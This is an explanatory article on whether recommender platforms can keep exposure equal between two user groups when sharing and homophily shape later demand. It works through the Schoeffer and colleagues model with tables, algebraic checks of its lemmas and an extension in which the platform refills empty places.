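# Can a platform keep exposure equal between two user groups when exposure shapes later demand?

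## What equal exposure means and how exposure changes demand

Recommender systems choose and order the posts, products or people that a website shows each visitor. Visitors look at only a few items, mostly those near the top, so the chance to be seen is scarce. Researchers call this exposure, and some who study fairness in machine learning ask how a platform should divide it between groups, such as men and women or the supporters of two parties. A platform divides exposure repeatedly, and what people see today affects what they click, share and write tomorrow, and whether they come back. Much of the research, however, treats the division as a single decision.

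*Online Platforms and the Fair Exposure Problem under Homophily* (Schoeffer, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) models a news platform whose readers lean left or right, with one article from each side on some issue. The platform chooses which readers in each group see which article at the start. Readers who like an article then pass it on, mostly to others in their own group. The question is whether the platform can get both groups to see their own side's article at the same rate, and whether it can keep those rates equal.

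Whether a platform can keep exposure equal depends largely on how often it can intervene. If it acts only at the start, exposure stays equal and constant only if the two groups' tastes and sharing habits balance exactly, which Schoeffer and colleagues expect almost never to happen. Keeping exposure equal, at least on average, is much easier if the platform can correct its choices in every round. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* that when a platform can raise a group's exposure by ranking it higher, a simple correcting rule shrinks the average gap towards zero. Meta has built a correction of this general kind into its delivery of some advertisements. But two groups with equal exposure can still receive very different numbers of likes, connections or sales.

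### Exposure received and exposure given

Exposure can be compared on the audience side, by what content reaches each group, or on the provider side, by how many people see each group's profiles, posts or products. Suppose the news platform has 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning readers and shows each of them their own side's article. Both groups of readers have the same exposure to their preferred article, but the left-leaning publisher has four times the exposure of the right-leaning one.

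Counting views is too crude when a page holds a list, since readers often never get to the bottom. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, therefore weight each position by the chance that a reader looks at it. Where a system draws its rankings partly at random, the exposure of item *i* is

Exposure(*i*) = Σₖ *P*(*i*, *k*) × *v*(*k*)

where *P*(*i*, *k*) is the chance that the item lands at rank *k*, *v*(*k*) is the chance that a reader sees rank *k*, and the sum runs over all ranks. A group's exposure is the average over its items. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use the same weights on both sides: adding up the weights of the ranks that one group's items occupy in a single reader's list gives that reader's exposure to the group, and averaging over all readers gives the exposure that the group receives from the platform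 as a whole.

A common assumption is that *v*(*k*) = 1/log₂(*k* + 1), which gives the top four ranks weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If two left-leaning articles take the top two places and two right-leaning ones the next two, the left has 1.63 units of exposure and the right 0.93. Alternating the articles narrows the gap to 1.50 against 1.06, but no fixed order of the four makes their exposure equal. If a random half of readers see the list in reverse order, each side gets 1.28 units on average.

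These weights turn small differences in popularity into large differences in exposure. Morik and colleagues imagine a front page with ten articles from each side, where 51 per cent of readers want only the right-leaning articles and 49 per cent want only the left-leaning ones. A platform that ranks by average popularity puts the right-leaning articles in places 1 to 10 and the left-leaning ones in places 11 to 20. The right-leaning articles then get about 65 per cent of all exposure under these weights, although their share of readers is only two percentage points larger.

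Whether exposure is equal also depends on whether it is totaled within each list or across all of them. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter, 2022) constructs a small example with ten readers and ten producers. The platform picks four candidates for each reader, then orders them, and the reader looks only at the top one. Producer J is a candidate for every reader but usually the least relevant. When the platform ranks by relevance, each producer gets exactly one view. When it shuffles each list, every candidate in a list has an equal chance of being seen, but J gets 2.5 views on average and six of the others get 0.75. Exposure can also be uneven across the audience. *RTs ≠ Endorsements* (Bartley and Lerman, 2024) points out that posts by a minority on a social network can appear in proportion to its numbers overall while individual users see almost none or almost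 nothing else, depending on whom they follow.

### Four targets

"Equal exposure" can mean at least four things over multiple rounds. Equal exposure at each step means that the two groups' rates match in every round. Constant fair exposure, a term from Schoeffer and colleagues, also requires the matching rate to stay the same from round to round. Average fair exposure requires only that the groups' totals over the whole period match, exactly or within set bounds. Equality of results compares what the groups gain from exposure, such as likes, connections or income.

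The invented figures below show four platforms over three rounds. Groups A and B have the same number of posts. Viewers like A's posts half the time and B's posts a quarter of the time.

| Platform | Views per post in rounds 1, 2, 3: group A | Views per post in rounds 1, 2, 3: group B | Equal at each step | Equal and constant | Equal on average | Total likes per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
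| Steady | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | yes | yes | yes | A 60, B 30 |
| Fading | 60, 40, 20 | 60, 40, 20 | yes | no | yes | A 60, B 30 |
| Taking turns | 60, 40, 20 | 20, 40, 60 | no | no | yes | A 60, B 30 |
| Compensating | 30, 30, 30 | 60, 60, 60 | no | no | no | A 45, B 45 |

Constant fair exposure guarantees equality at each step, which guarantees equality on average, but the reverse is not true in either case. Equal exposure also does not guarantee equal likes. In the click model that Singh and Joachims use, the chance of a click is the chance that a reader sees the item multiplied by the chance that the reader finds it relevant. A group with less appeal therefore needs more exposure to get the same number of likes, so the Compensating platform has to give B twice as many views as A.

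De Pasquale and colleagues favour targets that apply over time, because demand changes. A news site may have more sports readers at weekends and more political readers before an election, and a target over time lets it give each kind of article its share on the days when people want it. A site that must equalise exposure every hour has to show articles to people who have no interest in them. This argument seems right for sport but less convincing for politics, where the Taking turns platform could show one side's views before the vote and the other side's afterwards, and their average exposure would still be equal.

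Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, also found a gap between exposure and results in a less artificial setting. They simulated a service that suggests new contacts to 1,000 members, 65 per cent of whom belong to a majority group. Without intervention, the majority received 75.5 per cent of the exposure. A rule requiring equal exposure per member reduced this to 66.3 per cent, close to the majority's share of members. Majority members started with about 30 per cent more connections on average, and their lead still grew under the rule, though more slowly than without it. It grew because they asked for suggestions more often and their suggested contacts were more likely to become connections. Both causes are assumptions of the simulation, so the gap on a real network could be larger or smaller.

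### How exposure feeds back

In the table, viewers' tastes stay fixed whatever the platform does. On a real platform today's exposure changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour alters tomorrow's exposure or demand. That circle is a feedback loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by the part of the system that a decision changes:

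- A sampling loop changes who is present.
- An individual loop changes what people are actually like, for instance their opinions.
- A feature loop changes the platform's record of them, such as a click history.
- A machine-learning model loop changes the data on which the platform retrains its model.
- An outcome loop changes the very response that the model is trying to predict.

Users who pass content on fall outside these five categories, but the news example depends on them. Suppose 100 readers in each camp see their own side's article. Half of the left-leaning readers like it and pass it on to one person each; 40 per cent of the right-leaning readers do the same. If nobody shares across the divide, the next round reaches 50 people on the left and 40 on the right, and the round after that reaches 25 and 16. The gap comes from the different sharing rates, even though the platform started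 with equal exposure and did not favour either group afterwards. In practice some articles are shared across the divide, and how many depends on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with and pass content to others in their own group.

Exposure also affects who stays. Pagan and colleagues simulated the sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users and one item, which interested group 1 much more than group 2. When the platform did not recommend the item to a user, that user left and a newcomer took their place. To imitate homophily, the simulation picked each newcomer's group at random, with probabilities equal to the groups' current shares of users. Group 2 shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps and then stayed at that level. This is a steady state, meaning that the system remains in it once there. A steady state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance,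 and Pagan and colleagues regard this one as stable, at least locally. A stable state can still be unfair, and its stability means that a brief correction may wear off.

Providers also respond to exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators and three groups of readers, two of 100 and one of 10. A platform that shows everyone their best match sends both large groups to the first creator and the small group to the second, who reaches 10 of the 210 readers, or just under 5 per cent. In the example, creators with less than about 10 per cent of the exposure tend to quit. If the second creator quits, the small group suffers too, because the relevance of its best available item falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conversely, creators with enough exposure may improve their work and attract more demand.

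The remaining way exposure affects later demand is through the ranking model, which learns from its own past choices. Morik and colleagues describe a platform that ranks articles by how many people have read them so far. The order is random at first, but whatever the first visitor reads moves to the top, where more visitors see and read it. Even unlimited data will not correct the ranking, because the count reflects an article's position as well as its appeal. This can affect some groups more than others. When Pagan and colleagues let their simulated model learn only from users who had received the recommendation, its errors soon vanished for group 1 but lasted far longer for group 2, where few members ever received it.

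Whether feedback makes things better or worse depends on which loop is at work and what the platform can do about it. In the simulation of a feature loop, the platform initially underestimated group 2's interest, but new clicks gradually corrected the error. An individual loop instead drove the two groups' interests to opposite extremes.

### What to ask of each study

Much of the published evidence comes from studies in which the model doesn't keep learning from users' responses to its recommendations. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy while the model kept updating, either in a simulation or with live users. When results from studies that do run over time seem to conflict, the studies often have different set-ups. Asking three questions about each set-up resolves most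 of these apparent conflicts.

Studies differ in whether the platform sets exposure directly or users pass content on. Morik and colleagues study a platform that decides the order of every list. In the model by Schoeffer and colleagues, readers do most of the sharing, and their tastes and homophily determine where an article goes.

A platform that can act only once must predict all the later effects of its initial allocation. If it can act in every round, it can measure the exposure gap between the two groups and adjust, even if it predicts badly.

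A measure described as exposure may partly capture results. Schoeffer and colleagues, for example, use "exposure" for the number of users who click on an article and like it, which is already partly a result under the definitions used here.

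## A mathematical model in which the platform acts only once

The news example in the previous section is a simplified version of the model by Schoeffer and colleagues. In the full model, articles can also cross between the two camps. Anyone with a calculator can still work out each round from the one before, and so check the paper's conclusions.

Several other models have a platform that picks the first readers and then lets content spread. *Fair Information Spread on Social Networks with Community Structure* (2023) describes some of these models, which differ partly in how they define fairness. For example, Farnad and colleagues used four fairness rules in 2020. The first gives each community a number of first readers in proportion to its size. The second requires each community's coverage, the number of its people eventually reached, to be in proportion to its size. The third makes the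 lowest coverage of any community as high as possible. The fourth guarantees each community at least the coverage it could get by spreading its own allocation internally. All four rules concern either the starting allocation or the total coverage, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues want the two groups to match in every round, which is harder to achieve.

### The platform's one decision

Every user belongs to group A or group B. The groups' shares of all users, π_A and π_B, add up to 1 and never change. There are two articles, *a* and *b*. Group A tends to prefer *a*, and group B tends to prefer *b*. In round 1 each user sees one article. The platform chooses θ_A(*a*), the fraction of group A that sees article *a*, and θ_B(*a*), the fraction of group B that sees it. Everyone else sees article *b*. The platform does nothing after round 1.

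A user who is shown an article can see where it comes from and knows their own probability *p* of liking it. Reading it has a cost *c*, and liking it is worth *v*, so the user clicks only if *v* × *p* is at least *c*. The symbol ψ stands for the chance that a random member of a group, when shown an article, both clicks on it and likes it. For example, if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a group and *c* is half of *v*, half the group clicks. Those who click like the article 75 per cent of the time on average, so ψ is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

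ψ has four values, one for each pairing of a group with an article. The model assumes that, for any probability *p*, more members of group A have a chance greater than *p* of liking *a* than of liking *b*. The reverse holds for group B. If the two articles also have the same cost and value, ψ is always higher for article *a* in group A and for article *b* in group B.

The number of likes that article *a* gets from group A in round 1, as a fraction of all users, is

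l_A(*a*, 1) = π_A × θ_A(*a*) × ψ_A(*a*)

If a platform has 1,000 users, half of them in group A, and shows article *a* to half of that group, a ψ of 0.6 gives 150 likes, or 30 per cent of the group. This like rate is the model's measure of exposure.

### How an article passes from round to round

In each round, a new batch of users replaces the last, one for one. A place held by a member of group A goes to another member of A with probability q_A and to a member of B otherwise. Because of homophily, q_A and the corresponding probability for B, q_B, are both above one half. If the departing user liked the article, the newcomer sees the same one. If not, Schoeffer and colleagues assume that the newcomer sees nothing. A user who sees nothing can't like an article, so everyone who later takes that place also sees nothing.

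The groups keep their sizes only if the places that newcomers from group A take over add up to the group's share:

q_A π_A + (1 − q_B) π_B = π_A

The same condition can be written as (1 − q_A) π_A = (1 − q_B) π_B, which means that as many places pass from A to B as from B to A. If group A has 60 per cent of users and q_A is 0.8, then q_B has to be 0.7. The smaller group always passes a larger fraction of its places to the other group. Schoeffer and colleagues need this condition for their theorems. The values they later fit to real data violate it, but they report that this does not affect their simulations.

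The rule for later rounds follows from counting places. Take a single article and write l_A(*t*) for its likes from group A in round *t*. In the next round the places in group A that carry the article are q_A l_A(*t*), from likers within the group, plus (1 − q_B) l_B(*t*), from likers in group B. A fraction ψ_A of their new holders click on it and like it. So

l_A(*t* + 1) = ψ_A × (q_A l_A(*t*) + (1 − q_B) l_B(*t*))

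l_B(*t* + 1) = ψ_B × (q_B l_B(*t*) + (1 − q_A) l_A(*t*))

Dividing by group size turns likes into like rates. Let r_A be l_A divided by π_A, and r_B be l_B divided by π_B. The population condition then simplifies the first equation to

r_A(*t* + 1) = ψ_A × (q_A r_A(*t*) + (1 − q_A) r_B(*t*))

Group A's next like rate is therefore a weighted average of the two groups' current rates for that article, multiplied by the chance that group A likes it. Group A's own rate gets more weight because q_A is above one half.

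### A worked example

Suppose the groups are the same size and both passing probabilities are 0.8. In each group, ψ is 0.6 for the preferred article and 0.3 for the other. The platform shows each article to half of each group. The two groups are then symmetrical, so one table covers both.

| Round | Share of group shown its preferred article | Share shown the other article | Share shown nothing | Like rate, preferred article | Like rate, other article |
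|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 18% | 55% | 16.2% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 7.6% | 78.4% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 3.5% | 89.3% | 4.3% | 1.0% |

The 27 per cent in round 2 is 0.8 × 30 per cent from likers in the group itself, plus 0.2 × 15 per cent from likers in the other group. Of those who see the article, 60 per cent like it, or 16.2 per cent of the group.

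In the terms of the previous section, the platform achieves equal exposure at each step but not constant fair exposure, because the shared rate falls by nearly half every round. At the start, half of the readers see their preferred article, but by round 4 the share is about 67 per cent among those who still see anything. This happens because the other side's article loses more readers at each handover and no one reintroduces it.

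Schoeffer and colleagues also solve the rule for an arbitrary round. An article's likes in a group are the sum of two terms, each of which changes by a fixed factor per round. If *S* stands for ψ_A q_A + ψ_B q_B and *P* for ψ_A ψ_B (q_A + q_B − 1), the two factors are

½ (*S* + √(*S*² − 4*P*)) and ½ (*S* − √(*S*² − 4*P*))

In the example, the two factors are about 0.51 and 0.21. The term with the smaller factor soon becomes negligible, so likes end up falling by about half per round. If the larger factor differs between the two articles, their like rates must eventually separate, whatever the platform did at the start.

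The factors agree with the round-by-round rule, but the coefficients the paper prints in front of them do not. In the example, those coefficients give a negative number of likes in round 2 from the members of group A who got article *a* from group B, which is impossible. The round-by-round rule gives a positive number, so it is safer to use.

### The constant-exposure lemma

Constant fair exposure, as Schoeffer and colleagues define it, requires that in every round

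l_A(*s*) / π_A = l_B(*s*′) / π_B = *e*

Here *s* is either article, *s*′ is the other one and *e* is a fixed level. Read literally, the formula requires the two groups to like both articles at one common rate, because it covers both ways of pairing the articles with the same *e*. The accompanying text describes it as a condition on preferred articles, which would require only that group A likes *a* at the same rate as group B likes *b*. The difference matters later because the platform has slightly more freedom under the looser reading.

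The paper's lemma states that a platform can achieve constant fair exposure if and only if, for both choices of *s*,

ψ_A(*s*) × (q_A + (π_B/π_A)(1 − q_B)) = ψ_B(*s*′) × ((π_B/π_A) q_B + (1 − q_A))

and the platform shows each group's preferred article to a fraction *e* of that group in round 1.

Schoeffer and colleagues say that this condition will "almost certainly never occur in practice" because the groups have different preferences. The condition is an exact equation between quantities that the platform doesn't control. There is no reason to expect the tastes of left-leaning and right-leaning readers to satisfy it, and a small deviation from the required values is enough to break it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that their simplifying assumptions strengthen this negative result, because a platform that can't keep exposure equal and constant in such a simple setting is unlikely to manage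 it in a more complicated one.

### Checking the lemma against the model

The published condition and the published round-by-round rule do not agree. The following algebra is an independent check, separate from the paper's own proof.

The population condition makes the lemma much shorter. Divided by π_A, it says that the bracket on the left of the lemma equals 1. The bracket on the right equals π_B/π_A, because group B also keeps its size. What remains is

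π_A ψ_A(*s*) = π_B ψ_B(*s*′)

This equation compares numbers of likes, whereas the definition compares like rates. The two comparisons are equivalent only if the groups are the same size. One way to derive the printed condition is to start every like rate at the same level, calculate the next round's likes, and divide both groups' likes by group A's share. Dividing group B's likes by group B's share instead gives ψ_A(*s*) = ψ_B(*s*′). The paper also says that its condition equalises the "mass" (number) of users who click on an article, which suggests a comparison of totals.

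For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 users are in group A and 400 are in group B, with q_A at 0.8 and q_B at 0.7. In group A, let ψ be 0.4 for the preferred article and 0.2 for the other. In group B, let the corresponding values be 0.6 and 0.3. These values satisfy the lemma exactly. If the platform shows each article to half of each group, 120 members of each group like their preferred article in round 1, which is 20 per cent of group A but 30 per cent of group B.

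The totals don't stay equal either. In round 2, about 46 members of group A and 58 members of group B like their preferred article, or 7.6 and 14.4 per cent. So when the groups differ in size, the printed condition guarantees equal totals only in the first round, and does not guarantee equal like rates even then. Equal totals in round 1 do mean equality on the provider side, since each publisher's article gets 180 likes overall, but Schoeffer and colleagues define their target on the audience side.

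The lemma also uses *e* differently from the definition. In the definition, *e* is the share of a group that likes an article, but in the lemma it is the share that the platform should show the article to. If ψ is 0.6 and *e* is one half, half the group sees its preferred article but only 30 per cent of the group likes it, so the platform misses its target in round 1.

A more serious problem is that the level cannot stay constant. Suppose all four values of ψ are below 1. The fraction of places carrying an article into a new round that produce a like is at most the larger of the article's two ψ values. The article's total likes therefore shrink every round, however the places are allocated. Under the literal definition, all like rates start at *e*, and the average of two equal rates is again *e*. The next rate is ψ × *e*, which is lower, so the target fails in round 2. Matching tastes can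 keep two groups equal, as in the worked example, but the exception that the lemma seems to allow for constant exposure does not exist.

The looser reading, which covers only preferred articles, can be satisfied for one round longer. A platform can start with so many readers of *a* in group B that their likes make up for the losses in group A. In the worked example, it would show each group's preferred article to only about 10 per cent of that group and show the remaining 90 per cent the other group's preferred article. The like rate for preferred articles is then 6.2 per cent in both of the first two rounds. By round 3 the other group supplies fewer likes, and the rate falls to 3.8 per cent. No choice of starting fractions can keep the rate steady for three rounds. Group A's rate for *a* would hold steady twice in a row only if group B's rate for *a* stayed at the same higher level, which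 it cannot do because its only other source is group A's lower rate.

The decline may come partly from simplifications, since each user who likes something in the model reaches exactly one other person.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that their analysis extends to the case where a user is replaced by several newcomers. The number of likes need not fall in that case. In the worked example, it would hold steady if each user were replaced by about 1.97 newcomers and the platform began by showing 69 per cent of each group its preferred article. But the audience would nearly double every round, so likes per user would still fall by about half.

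### How exact the match has to be

In the model, the two groups can have equal exposure at each step if the level of exposure is allowed to change over time. This is simplest to achieve when the groups are mirror images, with the same size, the same passing probabilities and matching tastes. Real groups would only come close to this symmetry, so it matters how unequal exposure becomes when the groups differ slightly.

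Take the worked example again but lower ψ for article *b* in group B from 0.6 to 0.55.

| Round | Like rate for *a* in group A | Like rate for *b* in group B | Gap in percentage points | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.5% | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.2 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.7 | 1.48 |

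The small difference in taste compounds, and by round 5 group A's rate is almost 50% higher than group B's. The absolute gap never exceeds 2.5 percentage points and soon shrinks, because hardly anyone is still reading either article. A regulator who cared about the ratio would see a growing inequality, while one who counted the people affected would see most of the harm in the first two rounds. The lemma's "almost never" refers to exact equality, so it tells us little about cases that come close to equality.

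The platform could try to compensate at the start by showing article *b* to 54.5 per cent of group B instead of 50 per cent. Both groups would then begin with a like rate of 30 per cent, but the rates would differ again in round 2, at 16.0 and 14.9 per cent. The platform chooses only two fractions, and each further round adds at least one more equation that they must satisfy. Two fractions cannot satisfy all of these unless the groups' tastes and passing habits happen to make the equations consistent.

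Different group sizes can make exposure unequal even when the groups' tastes match. Suppose 60 per cent of users are in group A, q_A is 0.8, q_B is 0.7, and ψ is again 0.6 and 0.3 in both groups. Both rates are 30 per cent in round 1, but in round 2 they are 16.2 per cent in group A and 15.3 per cent in group B. The smaller group gives more of its places to outsiders and takes in more likes from the other group's readers, so its preferred article spreads less well among its own members.

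### Letting the platform refill empty places

Most of these difficulties come from the rule that an empty place stays empty. Schoeffer and colleagues leave interventions over time to future research, but a small change to their model shows what such interventions could do. Suppose that after users have passed their articles on, the platform may put either article into any empty place but cannot remove an article that a user has passed on.

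In the worked example, group A enters round 2 with 27 per cent of its members holding article *a*, 18 per cent holding article *b* and 55 per cent holding nothing. The platform gives *a* to another 23 per cent and *b* to another 32 per cent, which brings each article back to 50 per cent and the like rates back to 30 and 15 per cent. The platform must do the same for group B with the articles swapped. Users have not changed, so the same additions work in every later round, and exposure to preferred articles stays equal between the groups and constant across rounds.

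To achieve this, the platform must fill more than half of all places each round, but it needs only a count of who already holds which article.

Refilling also removes the need for matching tastes. Suppose ψ for the preferred article is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If the platform shows that article to 40 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B, its like rate is 24 per cent in both groups. Suppose also that ψ for the other article is 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B, the groups are the same size, and the passing probabilities are 0.8. The platform can then restore those shares every round.

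### When refilling fails

Because the platform can only add, refilling works as long as users do not pass on more of an article than the target allows. Let x_A and x_B be the shares of the two groups that the platform wants to see a given article in every round. The share of group A that receives it from other users is q_A ψ_A x_A from inside the group and (1 − q_A) ψ_B x_B from outside. The platform can hold its target in group A only if

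q_A ψ_A x_A + (1 − q_A) ψ_B x_B ≤ x_A

The same condition must hold for group B and for the other article. If the platform wants an article to reach the same share of both groups, the condition always holds, because the left side is an average of two numbers that are each smaller than the target. The condition fails when the platform wants one group to see very little of an article that the other group reads and likes a great deal.

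The table applies this to the worked example. "Own" is a group's preferred article.

| Target shares shown, own / other | Passed on by users, own / other | Added by platform, own / other | Like rates, own / other | Can the platform hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% / 66.7% | 20% / 20% | 13.3% / 46.7% | 20% / 20% | yes |
| 50% / 50% | 27% / 18% | 23% / 32% | 30% / 15% | yes |
| 86.4% / 13.6% | 42.3% / 13.6% | 44.1% / 0% | 51.8% / 4.1% | only just |
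| 95% / 5% | 45.9% / 12.6% | not possible | 57% / 1.5% in round 1 only | no |

In the last row, the platform aims for just 5 per cent of each group to see the other side's article, but users pass it to 12.6 per cent. Even if the platform fills every empty place with preferred articles, these reach only 87.4 per cent of each group in round 2. Both groups miss the target by the same amount, so their exposure is still equal.

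The first row meets the literal definition of constant fair exposure, with all four like rates at 20 per cent. Refilling can always achieve this in the one-to-one model. When every like rate is *e*, users pass each article to a share *e* of each group, while the platform needs to show it to a larger share, *e*/ψ. The only other requirement is that the values of *e*/ψ for the two articles add up to at most 1 in each group, which limits *e* to 20 per cent in the example. To reach that limit, the platform has to show two thirds of each group an article that they mostly don't like, and total likes per round are 40 per 100 users, compared with 45 under an even split.

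A small minority can run into the limit when the majority does not. Let group A be 10 per cent of users, with q_A at 0.55 and therefore q_B at 0.95. Both groups have a ψ of 0.9 for their preferred article and 0.3 for the other, and the platform wants 80 per cent of each group to see the preferred one. Users pass the opposite side's article to only 9.3 per cent of the majority, well under the 20 per cent allowed, but to 35.7 per cent of the minority. At most 64.3 per cent of the minority can therefore see their preferred article in round 2. The platform can still keep the groups equal, but only by lowering the target for both to about 67 per cent.

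Schoeffer and colleagues describe a related effect in another lemma, where a group that starts with only its preferred article ends up seeing more of the other one. Their condition for this effect cannot hold if the population condition holds and the passing probabilities are above one half. The leak still occurs in the model, as the minority's 35.7 per cent shows.

Refilling fails more generally when content goes viral. If the audience in the worked example stays the same size but each user who likes an article passes it to two people, an even split leads to users bringing the preferred article to 54 per cent of each group in round 2, above the target of 50. Even if the platform gives every remaining place to the other article, the preferred one rises to about 57 per cent in round 3. To keep to the target, the platform would have to demote or withhold articles that users have chosen to share.

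## The same model when exposure need only be equal on average

A platform that acts only once can't keep exposure both equal and constant, so Schoeffer and colleagues also study a weaker target. They add up each group's likes over all rounds and ask only that the totals be close. Write L_A(*a*) for the number of likes that article *a* gets from group A over the whole period. The platform must keep two ratios within bounds:

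δ_low ≤ L_A(*a*) / L_B(*b*) ≤ δ_high

δ_low ≤ L_A(*b*) / L_B(*a*) ≤ δ_high

The first ratio compares the groups' likes for their preferred articles, and the second compares their likes for the other side's article. The lower bound is below 1 and the upper bound is above 1. With bounds of 0.8 and 1.25, for example, neither group's total may be more than a quarter larger than the other's. The platform chooses the starting fractions that produce the most likes within these bounds.

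### What the two ratios compare

Schoeffer and colleagues want the bounds to stop a platform from showing each group only its preferred article. The bounds don't always do this, because both ratios compare one group with the other, not the two articles within a group. The worked example from the previous section has equal groups, passing probabilities of 0.8, and a ψ of 0.6 for the preferred article and 0.3 for the other. If every first reader in that example sees their own side's article, the two groups have equal totals for their preferred articles and equal totals for the other side's article, which reaches them only through sharing. Both ratios are then 1, so complete separation satisfies the bounds however tight they are.

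A target that counts individuals avoids this problem. Garimella, Parotsidis and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing Information Exposure in Social Networks*, also choose a few first readers for two opposing campaigns, but they maximise the number of people who see both or neither. In simulations on Twitter networks with 20 first readers, about half as many people saw only one side under their best method as under a rule that picked the most-followed accounts. Oddly, their target counts a topic that nobody hears about as perfectly balanced.

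The ratios also compare group totals, whereas the definition of constant fair exposure divides by group size. Suppose 600 users are in group A and 400 in group B, with matching tastes, and count only round 1. The platform shows article *a* to a share *x* of group A and article *b* to a share *z* of group B. The values of ψ cancel, and the upper bounds become

600*x* ≤ δ_high × 400*z*

600(1 − *x*) ≤ δ_high × 400(1 − *z*)

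Adding the two lines gives 600 ≤ 400 × δ_high, so no choice works unless the upper bound is at least 1.5. Over four rounds, with ψ at 0.6 and 0.3 and passing probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the smallest workable upper bound is still about 1.5. At that bound, the best starting allocation shows article *b* to all of group B and article *a* to 92.5 per cent of group A, and each group then gives its preferred article 1.02 likes per member. Bounds near 1 would therefore rule out equal treatment of members. With a 90 to 10 split between the groups, the upper bound would have to be about 9. Dividing each total by the size of its group would remove the problem.

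### Why the best choice is a corner

In this model, each first reader sets off a fixed expected number of likes, regardless of how many other people see the article. In the worked example, 100 readers who start with their preferred article lead to 118 likes over four rounds, and 100 who start with the other one lead to 47. The expected total is therefore linear in the number of first readers given each article. The bounds are also linear once both sides are multiplied out. For example, a maximum ratio of 1.25 means that L_A(*a*) is at most 1.25 × L_B(*b*). Maximising a linear total under linear bounds is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

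The platform chooses only two fractions, so each possible choice is a point in a square. The horizontal axis is the share of group A that starts with article *a*, and the vertical axis is the share of group B that starts with it. Each bound cuts off part of the square along a straight line, and the platform can choose any point in what remains, the feasible region. Points with the same total number of likes also lie on straight lines, all parallel. The point in the region with the most likes is therefore at a corner, or anywhere along a whole edge if there is a tie.

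Without bounds, the region is the full square, and at each of its corners each group sees only one article. If moving one member of group A from *b* to *a* adds likes, then moving every other member does too, so the platform moves them all.

The article that wins in a group is not always the one the group prefers. Suppose ψ is 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for *b* in group A, and 0.45 for *a* and 0.5 for *b* in group B. The groups are equal in size, and the passing probabilities are 0.8.

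| First readers | Likes over four rounds per 100 who start with *a* | Likes over four rounds per 100 who start with *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 208 | 28 |
| Group B | 91 | 85 |

Group B likes *b* slightly more, but *a* does very well in group A when members of group B pass it on. A platform that maximises likes and has no bounds to meet shows *a* to everyone. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, it shows *b* to all of group B, *a* to 81 per cent of group A and *b* to the other 19 per cent, and total likes fall by 13 per cent.

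### Who sees the mixture

Schoeffer and colleagues list every corner that could be the best one, and at half of them one group sees a single article while the other sees both. They describe the group that sees both as paying the "price of fairness" while the other group serves the platform's aim of collecting clicks. They also warn that the group shown a single article may get the one it likes less, which would matter a great deal before a referendum.

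The last possibility, that a group sees only its less-liked article, is less likely than their list suggests, because they do not show that every corner on the list is the best one for some set of tastes. Suppose group B sees only *a*, although it prefers *b*, and group A sees a mixture. The platform could move some members of both groups to their preferred articles, in proportions that leave the binding ratio unchanged. If the platform counts likes until sharing stops, the recursion implies that this swap always adds likes. Showing *a* to group B can help only through the copies that later reach group A, and the platform can reach group A more efficiently by showing it *a* directly. A group therefore risks seeing only its less-liked article when there are no bounds, but not when there are, unless two bounds happen to meet exactly at the edge of the square.

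### When no choice satisfies the bounds

Exact equality on average can be impossible, even with only a small difference in taste. It looks much easier than constant fair exposure because it gives the platform only two equations for its two fractions, however many rounds there are. But the solution may require showing an article to a negative number of people.

The table shows the platform's best start over four rounds in the worked example, with group B's ψ for its preferred article lowered from 0.6 to 0.55. The price of fairness is the number of likes without bounds divided by the number with them.

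| Largest ratio allowed in either direction | Group A that starts with *a* | Group B that starts with *b* | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 84% | 89% | 1.09 |
| 1.05 | 35% | 39% | 1.57 |
| 1.00 | no solution | no solution | – |

At 1.05, most people in both groups start with the article they like less. The problem starts because group A gives its preferred article too many likes. The platform can't just show *a* to fewer people, since every first reader in the model gets one of the two articles. Group A members who no longer see *a* see *b* instead, which raises group A's likes for *b*. To match that, the platform has to show *a* to more of group B, which lowers group B's likes for *b* and brings back the original gap.

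A platform that could leave some places empty would avoid most of this. If it showed no article to 13.5 per cent of group A and showed everyone else their preferred one, the totals for preferred articles would match, and the totals for the other articles would differ by only 2 per cent. Likes would fall by 7 per cent.

Schoeffer and colleagues give four conditions under which no starting point satisfies the bounds. Each ratio allows a strip between two lines, and there is no solution if one strip lies entirely beyond the other or if either strip misses the square. Loosening the bounds widens the strips, so the platform can always find a solution if the bounds allow enough inequality.

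Average exposure also has a ceiling. A group's average like rate for an article is highest when the platform shows that article to everybody in both groups, so that nobody sees the other article. In the original worked example, the ceiling for a preferred article is 29.5 per cent over four rounds and 12.7 per cent over ten, because likes die out but the average still includes the later rounds.

### When a group ends up with the other side's article

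The previous section mentioned a lemma by Schoeffer and colleagues about a group that starts with only its preferred article and later sees more of the other one. The lemma never applies in their model, because its first condition is

q_A π_A / ((1 − q_B) π_B) < 1

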